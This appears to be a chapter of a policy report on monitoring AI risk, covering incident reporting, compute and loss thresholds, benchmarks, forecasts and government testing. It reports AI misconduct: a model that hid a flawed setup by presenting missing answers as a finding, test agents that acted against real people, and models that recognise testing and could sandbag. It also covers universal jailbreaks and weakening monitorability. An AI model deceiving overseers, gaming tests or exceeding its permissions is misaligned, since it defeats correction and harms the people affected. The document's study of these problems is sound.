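Reporting should involve little paperwork if the definition of an incident is sensible. Anthropic's July review found one hack for every 47,000 test runs, so even a broad rule would have produced only three reports. A rule that covered every odd result would be much worse. Officials would be like the German officers with their thousand-source EIOS board, who read thirty times as much for one extra signal. Searching the records takes more work than filing the reports, and the company has to do it.

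Under-reporting is the more serious problem. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records can miss incidents without missing a deadline. Even if the law's definition of an incident had covered the false tip, Anthropic could have reported it in October, almost three months after it happened, and still been on time. A reporting requirement therefore needs to include keeping logs and searching them. METR has called for something similar, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

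Companies also have reasons to interpret a definition narrowly. The penalty for failing to report under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer, whereas a report may invite lawsuits and bad publicity. Employees could expose a company that did not report an incident, but late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

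Aviation reduces the same reluctance by making some reports safe to file. American pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. MITRE, the organisation that scored EMBERS, runs a similar confidential site for attacks on AI systems, according to the Anti-Corruption Report. Voluntary reports work best for small failures that companies are willing to share, and are a weak way to learn about failures that might end in court. Voluntary and mandatory reporting therefore work better together than either does alone.

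News trackers would still be useful as a check on what companies report. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face could file its own account if its case met the definition. Epidemiologists compare overlapping lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose officials receive 30 reports in a year, trackers find 40 incidents that meet the same definition, and 10 appear on both lists. The trackers found a third of the reported incidents, so if they also found a third of all incidents, the total is about 120, twice the 60 on the two lists combined. The actual number would probably be higher than this estimate, because large incidents tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Officials could make this estimate now using the confidential reports they hold. Outsiders could do so only if the anonymised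 summaries gave enough detail to match reports with news stories.

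## Monitoring AI capabilities

Incident reports cover harm that AI systems have already done. To prepare for the next models, officials need to know how fast AI is gaining dangerous abilities, preferably before anyone misuses them. In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that also funded EMBERS, launched a similar effort for technology in general. Its Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme aimed to detect emerging technologies from scientific papers and patents.

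### Counting papers and patents

Analysts who wanted to know which technologies were emerging had to rely on experts, one field at a time. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* called this time-consuming and noted that few people checked the results against later events. According to Murdick's slides for possible contractors, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition* (2010), FUSE's first manager wanted software to find patterns over time that mark a new capability. ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery* (2011) promised continuous coverage of the world's public technical literature. The software was supposed to make forecasts about groups of related documents two to five years ahead and give analysts enough evidence to decide whether to look further.

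FUSE ran until 2017, but its managers struggled to define a correct forecast. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020), which Murdick co-wrote, describes the main challenge as finding a defensible way to measure performance. MITRE could check an EMBERS alert against a newspaper, but a technology doesn't emerge on a particular day. *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics* (2021) cites a review that defined an emerging technology by its radical novelty, fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Software can measure growth, but impact may take a decade to judge.

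The 2020 paper therefore forecast only growth. By then Murdick had joined Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He and his co-authors divided the scientific literature into small clusters of related papers, which they called research communities, and predicted which would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Their method beat FUSE's accuracy targets in six of nine major fields. Forecasting growth is a much clearer test, although a field can also grow because it is fashionable or has new funding. *An indicator of technical emergence* also built on FUSE's text analysis, and IARPA drew on FUSE for the programme that ran the SciCast prediction market.

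A similar system would add little to AI monitoring today. It would confirm that research on language models is growing, which is already well known, and it would have no access to results that leading developers do not publish. It would also measure interest in a subject, but officials need to know what the latest models can do.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Scores can rise quickly. The best model scored 8% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge in many disciplines, when Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, but that model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

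Some benchmarks have little or no room left for scores to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity).

This matters for safety because companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities are limited, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains. A low score on a hard hacking test is fairly good evidence that a model can't do serious hacking. A perfect score doesn't show the model's limit, so the test stops being useful when the risk is highest. One suggested remedy is to give models unsolved problems, which can't run out in the same way but are hard to turn into a consistent measure.

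High scores can also exaggerate what a model can do. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

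According to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, newer models that Epoch tested in November all fell short of its standard for employees too. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the office tasks. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but a gap that large between two models with similar index scores is a reason not to read much into small differences on the index.

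If benchmark scores rise before models can do the corresponding work, the scores could serve as an early warning, but how much warning they would give is unknown. The gap between scores and real work has already closed for one of Epoch's tasks, making a basic chart. Epoch dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try. The gap may also be smaller for misuse, because a criminal doesn't need the reliability an employer does and can run a hacking tool a hundred times to get one success.

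Many benchmarks have faults. In October, Epoch reviewed eight and judged one verified and three flawed, but had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of any one bad benchmark, but a change in the trend still takes time to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration began in April 2024, and the analysis included a model released in November 2025, so Epoch identified it at least 19 months later.

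### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A company has to plan a large training run and obtain the chips for it, so regulators could in principle learn of the run before it ends and before the model has any benchmark scores. Legislators have therefore used compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26.

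In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. Outsiders had often assumed the models used more. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in an article that better algorithms had contributed so much to recent progress that total compute had become a poor guide to ability. According to 机器之心's Chinese account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

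The disclosure covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) described the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's wording was consistent with Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, being above the threshold.

Even so, a fixed compute threshold will miss more models as algorithms improve, and so go out of date as Google Flu Trends did. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a fifth every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold. Anthropic has urged legislators since June to lower the American threshold to 10^25. At that rate of progress, the change would offset about 17 months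 of improvement in algorithms.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a replacement based partly on pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

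Loss is useful as a warning because it is available early, before the developer trains the model further, and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders had been unable to see this before the figures were published. However, scores on Epoch's index did not speed up nearly as much, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

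Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the figures but argued against basing a limit on them. His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The losses below are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index:

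| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. A limit on loss alone would also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, he cited misbehaviour scores from automated tests of four recent Claude models, which fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest,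 Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect it was being tested.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but the argument from the table doesn't depend on trusting him, because public tests of the four models show the same gap between loss and ability. He proposes keeping loss as an early indicator and also measuring the finished model.

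### Expert forecasts

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score a year later on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. They expected about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In a 2025 follow-up, it compared their answers with what had happened. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three academic tests, including MATH. The superforecasters, who had done well on geopolitics for IARPA, did worse than the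 specialists on these AI questions, perhaps because they tend to start from base rates, which works badly when nothing similar has happened before.

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060. It is too early to check either date, but an estimate that shifts by 13 years in one year is a poor basis for planning.

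Extending trends has worked better, at least over short periods. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates to predict how highly users would rate future chatbots, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. It forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, and the best published result by then was about 81%. This is one forecast over less than a year, and extending a trend will miss a sudden jump.

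All of these forecasts except the 2023 survey's were about tests. Since models can do well on a test and still fail at the related job, forecasters who underestimated the scores may not have underestimated AI's effects on the world.

### What government testers see

Government testers can examine a model before its public release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects of these tests as cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. AISI's testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting round all of a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations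 of models, but they eventually broke through every system they tested.

Testers work by agreement with the developers. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run prepared tests but leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

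Tests of dangerous abilities are also risky to run. In August 2026 AISI reported that its agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. The agents had internet access so that they could work like real attackers. AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The pause left Britain with less warning about AI hacking abilities for several weeks.

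Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported that recent models often consider this possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the paper behind it describe a broader weakening of the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

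If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how well it will behave elsewhere. A cautious model might behave the same way regardless, but testers can't easily tell whether it would. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. Earlier warning systems rarely faced this problem. Influenza doesn't change in response to being monitored, though an enemy might have learned to deceive Raven Sentry.

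### Models that stay inside the company

Benchmark rankings cover mainly released models, and the strongest models are not released. Anthropic's December figures included three internal models:

| Anthropic model | Date | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model | August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | November 2026 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 |

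Anthropic thus had a model in September that outscored the best one its customers could use in early December. The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

This blind spot may grow. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some are discussing keeping future ones for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers. But a government test required only before release would never happen, even though employees might be using the model every day. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased internal model.

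### Developers' measures of their own research

Unreleased models matter partly because companies use them to build the next ones. If AI does a growing share of that work, progress could speed up before any benchmark reflects it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic gave a snapshot of its own figures in September 2026. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the first measure is meant to show when AI moves from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing the direction of research. The use of computing power is the easiest of the three for an outsider to verify.

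Outside reviewers have found such evidence hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk from automated research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had few respondents and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

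METR then made its own assessment, with far better access. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is reasonable. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state which evidence was missing, so readers know more about the gaps than they did about those in Singapore's SARS simulation. But they must take METR's judgement largely on trust, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

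Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That access would cover unreleased models and research, provided the evaluators can report what they find.

### Which result triggers which action?

Several companies have published rules of this kind, which name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model helps. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that these "if-then" commitments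 depend on accurate tests and that testing was not on track to be good enough to support them.

No government appears to have published an equivalent rule for itself. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AISI's trends report is "not intended to make policy recommendations". Avoiding recommendations may help AISI keep the companies' cooperation, but ministers remain free to do nothing about any result.

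Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. The Act specifies both who can issue a warning and what the Commission can do in response, which most of the systems in earlier sections did not. But it sets no test score that obliges the panel to warn or the Commission to act.

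The US government has restricted AI models without a published rule for doing so. Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November. Developers and the public therefore can't tell what test result would lead to another withdrawal.
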